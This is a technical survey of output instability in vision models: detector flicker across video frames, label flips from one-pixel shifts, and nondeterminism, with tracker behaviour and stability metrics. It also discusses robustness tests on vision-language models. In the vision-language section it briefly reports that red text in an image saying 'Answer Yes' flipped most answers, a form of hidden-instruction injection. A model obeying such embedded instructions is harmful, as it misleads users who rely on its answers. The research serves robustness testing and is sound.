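# Output instability in learned models: flicker, flipped predictions and differing results for the same input

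## What output instability is and how it reaches a decision

Output instability is a change in a learned model's output that no relevant change in the world explains. Suppose a pedestrian walks steadily across a road in daylight, in full view of a car's front camera, which takes ten images, or frames, in one second. The car's detector, a model that reports the objects in one image, reports her only in frames 1, 2, 4 and 7. She is on the road in all ten frames, and nothing happens there that could explain why she disappears from the output in frame 3 and returns in frame 4.

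The definition depends on the word "relevant", because many changes of output are correct. If the pedestrian steps behind a parked van, the detector should stop reporting her. If she walks at 1.4 metres a second, she moves 14 centimetres between frames, and her reported position should move with her. A draft standard on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025), which has since moved to the approval stage, uses "stability" for an output that stays the same when a specified disturbance alters the input, and "sensitivity" for an output that may change, but only within a limit. A tester has to choose between the two before the test begins.

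Output instability takes three forms, which differ in what one compares.

A *flip* is a difference in a model's class, answer or decision between two similar inputs that it should treat alike. An earlier part of the same standard, ISO/IEC (2023), gives the example of a network that labels an image "car" and a tester who checks whether changing one pixel changes the label. Two wordings of the same question to a language model are also such a pair of inputs.

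*Flicker* occurs across consecutive video frames when the same object repeatedly appears and disappears in the output or its label keeps changing. The scene changes slightly between frames, so the tester needs a record of what was actually on the road.

A model shows *nondeterminism* when it gives different outputs for the same input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes "consistency", which is sameness across repeated runs under identical conditions, from "robustness", which concerns changed conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and places paraphrased or reformatted inputs under robustness.

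The pedestrian's case is flicker. An engineer could also check for nondeterminism by running the recorded frame 3 through the detector a hundred times. If the detector misses her every time, the cause is how the model responds to that image. If it detects her in some runs, the computation itself varies.

### What a detector reports, and what a tracker does with it

For each object, a detector gives a box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections from weak to strong, but it does not necessarily equal the probability that a detection is correct. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) note in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that weather, light and other operating conditions make both predictions and scores fluctuate, so that some wrong detections get high scores and some correct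 ones get low scores.

Software then keeps candidates that score at or above a decision threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.50, a pedestrian who scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next is detected in the first and missed in the second, although the model's response to her hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would keep her in both frames, but it would also admit a shadow that scores 0.43.

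That shadow would be a *false positive*, a report of an object that does not exist. A *miss*, or false negative, is an object on the road that the detector does not report. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a false positive can cause unwanted braking, and a miss can keep the vehicle from braking when it should.

Testers count a reported box as a hit if it overlaps enough with a box that a person drew around the object. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues report in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that common minimum values for driving images are 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, a reported box of the same size that is 10 pixels too far to the left has an IoU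 of 30/50, or 0.6, and counts as a hit. At 15 pixels the IoU falls to 25/55, about 0.45, and the tester records both a miss and a false positive, although the detector reported the pedestrian in both cases. A box that jitters by a few pixels can therefore look like flicker in a test score.

A detector of this kind handles each frame separately. A tracker links its detections across frames into one record per object, called a track. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of an object's position and motion. In each frame, the filter predicts where the object's box should be, then corrects the prediction with the matching detection if there is one. If there is none, the tracker can continue the track from prediction alone, which engineers call coasting, while the filter's uncertainty grows. Most trackers also require the detector to find an object in a set number of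 frames before the system acts on it, a step called track confirmation.

### From the camera to the brakes

Information from the scene passes through a sensor, a model, a threshold, a tracker, a plausibility check and a controller before it reaches the brakes. In their simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues condensed this chain into *R* = DP(*W* + *E*), where *W* is the world, *E* is the error that sensing and perception introduce, DP is the driving policy, which decides how to move, and *R* is the vehicle's response. The policy receives only the sum of *W* and *E*, so it cannot directly determine that a pedestrian whose detection disappeared in frame 3 is still on the road. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of how sensor attacks disrupt autonomous vehicles, examines whether each downstream part damps, preserves or amplifies an error from upstream. A part can do any of these to instability, and can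 also conceal it.

The **sensor** can add instability before the model runs. Electronic noise, or a change of exposure as the car leaves the shade, alters the pixels even when the pedestrian stays the same. A longer exposure averages out some noise but adds blur. If the camera freezes, it sends the same image repeatedly, so the output downstream stays perfectly steady whatever happens in front of it.

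The **model** removes instability where training has made it insensitive to slight differences in its input, and adds instability where a slight difference changes a score a lot. Moving a network to other hardware can also affect stability, and the ISO/IEC draft calls for statistical tests after the arithmetic changes or numerical expressions are reordered. Concealed instability is harder to catch in the model because, as Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati point out in *TRIM* (2026), neural networks can silently miss objects while their outputs still look plausible.

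A **threshold** turns a model's score into a yes or a no, so a small change in a score near the threshold can flip the decision. The threshold also hides any change that doesn't cross it. If the threshold is 0.5, an object whose score swings between 0.95 and 0.55 is detected in every frame, and downstream software that receives only the yes or no gets no indication that the object was nearly missed.

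The **tracker** can do all three. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tracker can delete a confirmed track after a brief miss, caused for example by blur or partial occlusion. When the detector recovers, the tracker starts a new, tentative track. If that track needs several detections to be confirmed, the object stays out of the output for longer than the detector missed it. The paper's remedy is to keep the track in the output for at most two consecutive missed frames, and only if the last real detection scored at least 0.5. On dashcam video, this rule raised average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617. Allowing five or eight missed frames lowered accuracy in pilot tests because stale boxes stayed in the output.

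The table shows a rule of this kind applied to the pedestrian. The scores are invented, the threshold is 0.50, and the tracker confirms a track after two consecutive detections.

| Frame | Score | Detector | Tracker that coasts for two frames | Tracker that coasts for one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | reported | awaiting confirmation | awaiting confirmation |
| 2 | 0.54 | reported | reported | reported |
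| 3 | 0.48 | missed | predicted | predicted |
| 4 | 0.52 | reported | reported | reported |
| 5 | 0.47 | missed | predicted | predicted |
| 6 | 0.44 | missed | predicted | track deleted |
| 7 | 0.51 | reported | reported | awaiting confirmation |
| 8 | 0.49 | missed | predicted | absent |
| 9 | 0.46 | missed | predicted | absent |
| 10 | 0.48 | missed | track deleted | absent |

With two frames of coasting, the pedestrian stays in the output from frame 2 to frame 9 without flicker, but five of those eight boxes are predictions, and a controller that receives only boxes cannot distinguish them from detections. With one frame of coasting and the same detector output, she disappears at frame 6 and does not return. The tracker withholds the correct detection in frame 7 because its track is still unconfirmed.

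A tracker calculates speed from successive positions, so errors in position can also cause errors in speed. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. Repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns across the oncoming vehicle's path.

A **plausibility check** tests an output against physics, earlier outputs or another sensor. If the pedestrian's position jumps four metres in a tenth of a second, her implied speed is 40 metres a second, and the check can reject the jump. But sudden changes are sometimes real, and a check that rejects the first detection of a child running out from behind a van causes a miss. Some checks replace a rejected value with the last accepted one, which gives the controller a smooth signal that hides the rejection. A second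 sensor can prevent a miss if the system accepts a detection from either sensor. *SoK* notes that the combined system may then miss an object only if both the camera and the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, miss it.

The **controller** then turns the list of objects into commands, often using thresholds of its own. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a vehicle whose perception estimates how far it has strayed sideways from its path, and whose controller brakes hard whenever the estimate passes a set value. If the estimate hovers around that value, the braking command switches on and off even though the vehicle is holding a steady course. Hysteresis, a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off, removes much of this switching. Instability in perception does not show in the vehicle's behavior when the command would have been the same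 anyway. For example, a car already stopping for a red light does not react differently if the pedestrian drops out of the object list for one frame.

The **physical action** damps short disturbances, because a car has mass and its brakes take time to build pressure. Even full braking, at 8 metres per second squared, slows the car by only 0.8 metres per second in a tenth of a second. Braking also affects the next image, because it tips the nose of the car down and shifts the camera's view.

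The chain for a medical image is often much shorter. When a program marks suspicious areas on a single scan, the model's output passes through a threshold and a clinician reads the result. A tracker can't smooth the output because there is no next frame, and the clinician will notice a flip only if someone repeats the scan or runs the program again.

### Equal accuracy, unequal gaps

Accuracy scores do not measure output instability. Suppose two detectors each process 100 frames with one pedestrian in view throughout, and each detects her in 90% of them. Detector A's ten misses are isolated frames, while detector B's are consecutive. At 10 frames a second, detector A never loses her for more than a tenth of a second, but detector B misses her for a whole second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres.

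Average precision cannot separate the two cases because it pools the boxes from all frames without regard to their order, so shuffling the frames would not change the score. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, list timing first among the things that such scores leave out. They illustrate it with a similar pair of vehicles, one that a detector loses often but briefly and another that it loses for longer. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a survey of a widely used family of detectors, finds that most of the family's benchmarks still evaluate individual images, although many applications run on continuous video.

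Stability also has no single measure that could be reported alongside accuracy. If the misses fall within the clip, detector A's output switches between present and absent twenty times and detector B's only twice, so B is more stable by a count of switches. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports both the average length of unbroken detection and the longest interruption, and these two measures would rank the detectors in opposite orders.

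Whether detection frequency or gap length matters more depends on what the vehicle is doing. In their 2020 simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a model that dropped objects at random. They varied the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps separately. The simulated car followed another vehicle towards a red light. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to about 75% of frames. Gap length had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when detections were rare, which favours detector A.

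In a second scenario from the same study, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The detector found her in every frame, but the tracker sometimes failed to link her to earlier detections and treated her as a new object. As the chance of a lost link approached one half, the system could no longer estimate her speed, did not predict that she would enter the lane, and did not brake. For an obstacle already in the lane, frequent short losses had been the easier kind to handle. The study used hand-made error models in one simulator with a driving system of that period, so the 75% figure is not a general limit. But the effect of errors seems likely to depend on the situation in other systems too, since any planner that forecasts a path needs a speed.

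A stable model can still be wrong every time. A detector that misses the pedestrian in all ten frames shows no flicker, and one that places her a metre too far away in every frame may give a smooth track. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models a bounded bias separately from random jumps and measurement noise. Comparing a model's outputs can expose the jumps and the noise, but to find the bias a tester needs a reference from outside the model, such as a second sensor or a person's record of where the pedestrian was.

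## Why a small change in the input flips a prediction

In the pedestrian example, the detector misses her in frame 3 because her score falls just below the threshold, but the threshold doesn't explain why the score falls. The image of a distant pedestrian may move by only a pixel or two between frames a tenth of a second apart. Research on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, shows how such a small shift can change a score.

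### The decision boundary and the margin

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are equal, and the margin measures how far an input is from such a tie. For a model that chooses among answer options, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, define it as

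margin(*x*) = *s*(*o*\* | *x*) − max *s*(*o* | *x*), with the maximum taken over all *o* ≠ *o*\*

where *s* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an option and *o*\* is the option it chooses. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.50 and "wolf" 0.40, the margin is ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22. With 0.90 and 0.05 it is 2.89. A change in the input flips the answer if it raises the runner-up's score, relative to the winner's, by more than the margin. A flip can therefore result from a narrow margin, from a large change in the scores, or from both.

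### How keeping every second position breaks shift invariance

A convolutional network, for years the standard design for image recognition, applies the same small filter at every position in the image and records the responses in a grid called a feature map. If the image moves one pixel to the right, so does the feature map. Many networks then sum or average the last feature map over all positions, so the result does not depend on where the responses are. On this reasoning, a shift should never change the label.

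Shifting an image slightly can change a convolutional network's output. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) attributes this to a step that saves computation. At several points, most networks keep only every second position of a feature map, which is called a stride of two. The losses accumulate with depth, so InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks examined, ends up with one position for every 60 pixels in each direction. Azulay and Weiss therefore expect its output to stay exactly the same for only 1 in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

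Suppose a filter detects part of an object, such as an eye, and responds only when the part is exactly at the centre of its field of view. The filter runs along a row of seven positions, and the network keeps only the responses at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the eye is at position 3, the network keeps the response. If the eye moves to position 4, the network discards the only response, so no sign of the eye reaches the later layers.

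The remedy from signal processing is to blur the map before discarding positions, which spreads each response to its neighbours. The table shows both cases, using a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 from a calculation by Azulay and Weiss.

| Step | Eye at position 4 | Sum | Eye at position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Every second position, no blur | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
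| Response after blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second position, after blurring | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Values of 5 or less set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Blurring works here because the kept positions still carry enough information to rebuild the full map. If *r*(*x*) is the response at position *x*, and the *xᵢ* are the kept positions, this condition reads

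*r*(*x*) = Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *xᵢ*) *r*(*xᵢ*)

where *B* is a fixed function that fills in the values between samples. Summing both sides over all positions gives Σₓ *r*(*x*) = *K* Σᵢ *r*(*xᵢ*), with a constant *K* that is the same wherever the object is. A shift does not change the sum over all positions, so it cannot change the sum over the kept ones either.

According to the sampling theorem, the condition holds only if the network samples the map at least twice as often as its highest frequency, the fastest rate at which its values rise and fall across positions. A single 1 in a row of zeros contains very high frequencies. If the samples are too sparse, those frequencies cause aliasing, a distortion of the sampled map that depends on the object's exact position.

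The last row of the table shows why blurring does not fully solve the problem. After each convolution, a network applies a nonlinear step, such as setting weak responses to zero. This makes sharp edges in a smooth map and so creates new high frequencies. In the table, the two sums agree after blurring and sampling, then differ again. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights, so adding blur is not enough to rule it out.

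### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss tested networks that others had already trained, using 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared the top label before and after a one-pixel change, which they made in four ways:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally.
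- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background, and moved it one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from nearby pixels.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

People cannot see the difference within any of these pairs. Moving the crop flipped the label in 5 to 14% of images for VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which were widely used at the time. Moving a small photograph on a black background flipped it in 11 to 29%. Azulay and Weiss applied the same change to every image, whereas an adversarial search looks for a change that makes the model misclassify each particular image.

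When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with the depth of the layer, as the aliasing account predicts.

They also tested networks with a blur before each subsampling step, a design Zhang proposed in 2019. These networks still changed their prediction for a small photograph on a black background about 15% of the time. In a test on very small images, removing subsampling altogether made a network fully invariant with similar accuracy, but this requires too much computation for larger images.

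Data augmentation, the other common remedy, trains a network on many shifted and resized copies of each photograph. All the networks in the experiment were trained this way. Azulay and Weiss argue that augmentation teaches invariance only for images that resemble the training set, and that photographers' habits make that set narrow. Nearly every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet, for example, appears in a centred close-up of its face. When they ranked test images by how similar each was to its ten nearest training images, the flip rate was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical. All of these images had gone through the crop procedure used in training, so an unfamiliar background cannot explain the difference.

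### Newer image models

Researchers then tried much larger training sets and networks designed to avoid aliasing. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested both on 1,000 ImageNet images. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by removing one column of pixels from one side of the image and adding a new column on the other. Earlier work had mostly used cyclic shifts, in which the column that leaves on one side reappears on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera.

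The table gives results for one-pixel shifts. A "worst shift" flip means that at least one possible shift changes the label. For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used each model's internal description of an image to find the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class, then checked whether the worst shift changed the match.

| Model | Label flips, random shift | Label flips, worst shift | Nearest picture changes, worst shift |
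|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| open-CLIP, trained on 2 billion image-text pairs | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2, trained on a very large unlabelled set | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC, a convolutional network built to avoid aliasing | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

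Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, that one pixel significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the last column. That test is strict because many pictures of the same class are nearly equally similar. Label flips are much rarer, and the best newer models flip labels less than half as often as ResNet50. Training set size alone does not explain this improvement, since open-CLIP does no better than ResNet50.

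The last row shows a remedy that needs no retraining. A simple function scores every possible smaller crop of the image, and the model receives only the crop with the highest score. Each score depends only on the pixels inside the crop, so the same crop usually wins after the image has shifted, and the model's input stays identical. The method fails only if the shift pushes the winning crop out of the image or brings in one with a higher score. It lowered DINOv2's accuracy by between one and two percentage points, and it works only for shifts by whole pixels.

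Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, have a similar problem. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift therefore changes the contents of every patch, and the attention layers that follow do not undo the change. Michaeli and Soudry modified XCiT-Small, a transformer with a different form of attention whose output already shifts along with its input, by changing the patch step and the other layers that broke shift invariance. Random cyclic shifts by whole pixels changed 8.6% of the original model's labels but only 0.5% of the new version's. The new version needed more computation, and its accuracy was almost the same (81.8% against 82.0%). *Parameter-Efficient Architectural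 Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change that makes a convolutional network shift-invariant by construction.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes, but answered no after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. The probability of "yes" changed greatly, so the flip cannot be explained by the two answers having been nearly equally likely to begin with.

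In their main experiment they altered each image in 27 ways: sideways shifts and cropping or padding by up to 16 pixels, shrinking to 90%, rotation by 30 degrees either way, and red text across the middle such as "Answer 'Yes'". Most of these are mild, but anyone would notice a 30-degree rotation, and the text is an instruction that a model may follow. They turned off random sampling and calculated two measures. The share of changed answers is

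*AV* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σₛ **1**[*M*(*Sᵢ*) ≠ *M*(*s*)]

where *M*(*Sᵢ*) is the model's answer for the original image *i*, *s* runs over its altered versions, **1**[…] equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree, and *Z* is the total number of altered images. The share of images with at least one change is

*V* = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *Vᵢ*

where *N* is the number of images and *Vᵢ* equals 1 if every altered version of image *i* gets the original answer. The results below are for NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about ordinary photographs. The last two rows cover only its first 560 images.

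| Model | Changed answers | Images changed at least once | Images changed at least once by a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 11% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% | 19% |

The 93% for GPT-4o comes mainly from the red text, which alone changed the answer for 92% of images. Wani and colleagues later separated the effect of reading the text from that of covering part of the picture. In Qwen3-VL-2B, an empty box flipped 4.3% of answers, random characters 6.4%, and text that named an answer 19.2%. Flips of this last kind are closer to following an instruction hidden in the image than to the instability that a shift causes. Under shifts alone, GPT-4o and Gemini were about as unstable as the far smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

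### Flips concentrate in certain images

The two measures together show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flips are concentrated on some images. Overall, 7% of changes flip its answer. If each of the 27 changes had an independent 7% chance of flipping the answer on every image, 14% of images (0.93²⁷) would never flip and 86% would flip at least once. Only 36% did. Some changes flip more answers than others, but this cannot explain the gap, because with independent flips it would raise the expected figure above 86%.

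With 27 changes per image and a 7% flip rate, the average image has 1.9 flips. Since 64% of images have none, the other 36% must average more than five each. A test that applies one mild change to each image will therefore miss most of these fragile images, but one that applies a few dozen changes to each will usually find them.

The model also tends to get fragile images wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under the image changes, which implies roughly 56% for the others. When the answer also stayed the same after the question was reworded and translated, accuracy reached 91%. Confidence accounts for much of this link, and its correlation with stability under image changes was 0.76. Stability is still useful where a model gives no reliable confidence score. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability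 of small open models to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. At a precision of 92%, their predictor identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. But that precision is only 10 percentage points above Gemini's 82% accuracy across all the questions, and about one in eleven of the Qwen answers that stayed the same in every test was wrong.

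### Models from 2025 and 2026

Larger models have not been steadier than smaller ones in the same family. Wani and colleagues repeated the image changes on eight models and counted the images whose answer changed at least once. The share of such images rose from 38% in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 48% in the 4-billion-parameter version. It also rose from 20% to 26% between the smaller and larger versions of LLaVA-OneVision, and from 47% to 67% between those of Gemma-3. The larger model was more accurate in all three comparisons.

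Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. In 27,944 trials with shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times. Nearly 5% of its answers changed between right and wrong, but its accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested two leading commercial models on physics questions that need several steps of reasoning. They made up to 15 versions of each image, randomly brightened or darkened by about half a stop, which is a slight exposure error. At least one version changed the answer for 9.6% of images with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 47.6% for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B, also open. Claude's rate was more than twice GPT-5.5's, although the two models were almost equally accurate (91.8%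 and 93.2%).

Nondeterminism may cause some of the commercial models' flips. A model that gave a different answer to the identical image in 1% of runs would change its answer at least once in 15 runs on 14% of images. The image also matters, because 31 of GPT-5.5's 41 flips were on images that also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a flip can begin with a single word. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two versions of an image until it wrote "a" for one and "another" for the other, then reached different answers. At 93% of the points where the text diverged, the probabilities of the two most likely next words were less than 0.3 apart, compared with 12% of other points. The margin of the answer to the original image was almost useless for predicting a flip. A long answer contains many word choices, and any close one can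 change the text that follows.

### Changes inside the model, and attempts to reverse a flip

A model's internal state can change a lot while its answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues measured how far an altered image moved Qwen3-VL-2B's internal representation, as a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated images. Shifts moved it by 4% on average and rotations by 9%, while text that named an answer moved it by 78% but left about four in five answers unchanged. The 78% partly reflects different wording, because they measured it from answers the model composed freely. Geometric changes cause little drift but still flip 6 to 12% of answers, so an engineer who monitored only the size of the drift would miss many of these flips.

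There is mixed evidence on whether a model's internal state changes more when its answer flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues found larger changes on average when the answer flipped. Jung and colleagues found that the changes were nearly the same size whether or not the answer flipped, but differed in direction, and they used this difference to build a correction method called FlipDir. They collect pairs of images, each with an original and a version that flips the answer, and calculate eight main directions from the differences in internal state within each pair. When the model processes a new image and the two most likely next words are close in probability, FlipDir reduces the part of the internal state that lies along those directions.

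Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and type of image change, FlipDir restored the original answer in 44 to 67% of flipped cases, but it also changed answers that needed no correction. For Qwen3-VL-8B on physics questions with altered exposure, it restored about 118 of 183 flipped answers and changed about 54 of 429 answers on unaltered images. If most images in use are unaltered, the new changes could outnumber the repairs. The restored answer may also be wrong, since FlipDir only recovers what the model originally said. FlipDir needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and type of change, as well as access to the model's internal state, which companies do not give to outside users of models such as GPT-5.5.

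## Flicker in video and how it is measured

Between consecutive video frames, objects move, the light changes, the camera refocuses and adds fresh noise, and people pass in front of one another. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, by Tung, Goel and colleagues, shows two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart that look the same to a person. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, misses a woman in the earlier frame and a man in the later one. It finds three of the four people each time, so its accuracy does not change.

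### What makes a detection come and go

The simplest cause of flicker is a detection score that hovers around the threshold. Besides blur and partial occlusion, Taherin and colleagues name changes in lighting and in the object's apparent size as reasons for a sudden drop in the score. Differences between frames that are too fine for a person to notice can also cause flicker. Tung and colleagues found that compressing or sharpening each image before detection made detectors up to 5.1% more consistent from frame to frame, with no loss of accuracy.

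Flicker can also arise after scoring. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, often an IoU of 0.5. Suppose one box covers a whole pedestrian and scores 0.80, while another stops at her knees and scores 0.79. If the two scores swap in the next frame, each changes by only 0.01, but the reported box loses a quarter of its height. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) replaced this step with an average of the overlapping boxes, weighted by score, which improved both accuracy and stability with almost no extra computation.

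A pulsing light can make a detector's score for an object rise and fall while nothing else in the scene changes. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a white car fitted with red and blue emergency lights, first with the lights off and then flashing. They ran publicly available detectors on the frames. The scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but the scores from YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD repeatedly dropped below 0.4 with the lights flashing. In a dashcam recording, the scores rose and fell 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured. Feldman and colleagues attribute the drops to flare, which changes the colours of the car in the image.

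The effect depended on the ambient light and the lamp. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. Its score stayed at 0.9 or higher in about 90% of frames with a blue lamp, but fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue set. None of the three common trackers tested made up for the lost detections. At 1.3 pulses a second, one cycle lasts about 18 frames on that 24-frame-a-second dashcam, so a run of low scores can easily last longer than the two frames for which Taherin and colleagues keep an unsupported track.

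Feldman and colleagues began this work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so they could not determine what caused those crashes. Investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary factor. Their remedy removes flare from the image and runs a second detector, trained on images with emergency lights, alongside the original. It reduced the range of the score's fluctuation by 0.33 for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

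LED lamps that look steady can flicker in video, because many circuits dim an LED by switching it on and off faster than the eye can follow. If a traffic light is lit for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a 1-millisecond exposure, short enough for bright daylight, falls entirely within the dark phase about 70% of the time. The light then looks steadily green to a driver but is dark in most frames. A 10-millisecond exposure always collects one pulse's worth of light, but it may be too long for a sunny day.

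### A ten-frame track, counted by hand

The pedestrian from the first example is on the road for ten frames, and the detector finds her in frames 1, 2, 4 and 7. In the table, ● marks a detection and ○ a miss. The second and third rows rearrange the same four detections and six misses, and the last row shows a detector that never finds her. An interruption is a run of misses that follows a detection. A status change is a switch between detected and missed from one frame to the next.

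| Track | Misses | Interruptions | Status changes | Longest gap (frames) | Average unbroken detection (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: ●●○●○○●○○○ | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Scattered: ●○●○●○○●○○ | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Grouped: ●●●●○○○○○○ | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Never detected: ○○○○○○○○○○ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first three rows all have a miss rate of 60%, but the number of status changes ranges from one to seven, and the longest gap ranges from two to six frames. The track that is never detected has no interruptions or status changes, so it is the most stable of the four by either count.

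*Following the Flow* divides both the longest gap in detection and the average length of unbroken detection by the time the object is present, so that long and short appearances can be compared. The original track then scores 0.3 for the gap and 0.13 for unbroken detection. A detector that never finds the object gets the worst possible scores, 1 and 0.

### Scores that need labelled tracks

Zhang and Wang turned the count of status changes into a *fragment error*:

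*E*_F = (1/*N*) Σₖ *f*ₖ / (*t*ₖ − 1)

Here *N* is the number of labelled tracks, *f*ₖ is the number of status changes in track *k*, and *t*ₖ is its length in frames. The error is 5/9 (0.56) for the original track above, 0.11 for the grouped one and 0 for the one that was never detected.

Zhang and Wang's *centre-position error* measures how much a box jitters around the object. In each frame, they measure the horizontal and vertical offsets of the reported box's centre from the labelled box's centre, and divide them by the labelled box's width and height respectively. The error is the standard deviation of these values along the track, averaged over tracks. The *scale-and-ratio error* does the same for the box's size and proportions. They average each of the three errors over a range of score thresholds and IoU minimums, then add them.

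A standard deviation is not affected by constant error. A detector that places a 40-pixel-wide box 10 pixels too far left in every frame has a centre-position error of zero. A detector whose box alternates between 5 pixels left and 5 pixels right has an error of 0.125, even though its box overlaps the pedestrian better in every frame. Zhang and Wang chose to leave out constant offsets because accuracy scores already count them.

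Jitter of a single pixel can matter in driver assistance, where a system can estimate the time to a collision by dividing a box's width by its growth rate. At 10 frames a second, a box 40 pixels wide that grows by one pixel per frame gives an estimate of four seconds. If the next box is one pixel too wide, the estimate falls to about two seconds, and if it is one pixel too narrow, the object does not appear to be approaching.

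Zhang and Wang tested whether stability is separate from accuracy by running two detectors with eight combinations of processing steps on 16 video sequences. Accuracy correlated relatively weakly with all three stability errors (fragment, position and size). Position and size errors correlated more strongly with each other than either did with fragment error. Smoothing the boxes with a tracker mainly improved stability, while copying detections into neighbouring frames mainly improved accuracy.

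Accuracy and stability can still improve together. Tung and colleagues compared four detectors and found that Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN were both more accurate and more consistent than the faster RetinaNet and SSD. Their consistency measure compares two adjacent frames, *i* and *j*:

*C* = (|*G*ᵢ ∩ *G*ⱼ| − |*M*ᵢⱼ| − |*M*ⱼᵢ|) / |*G*ᵢ ∩ *G*ⱼ|

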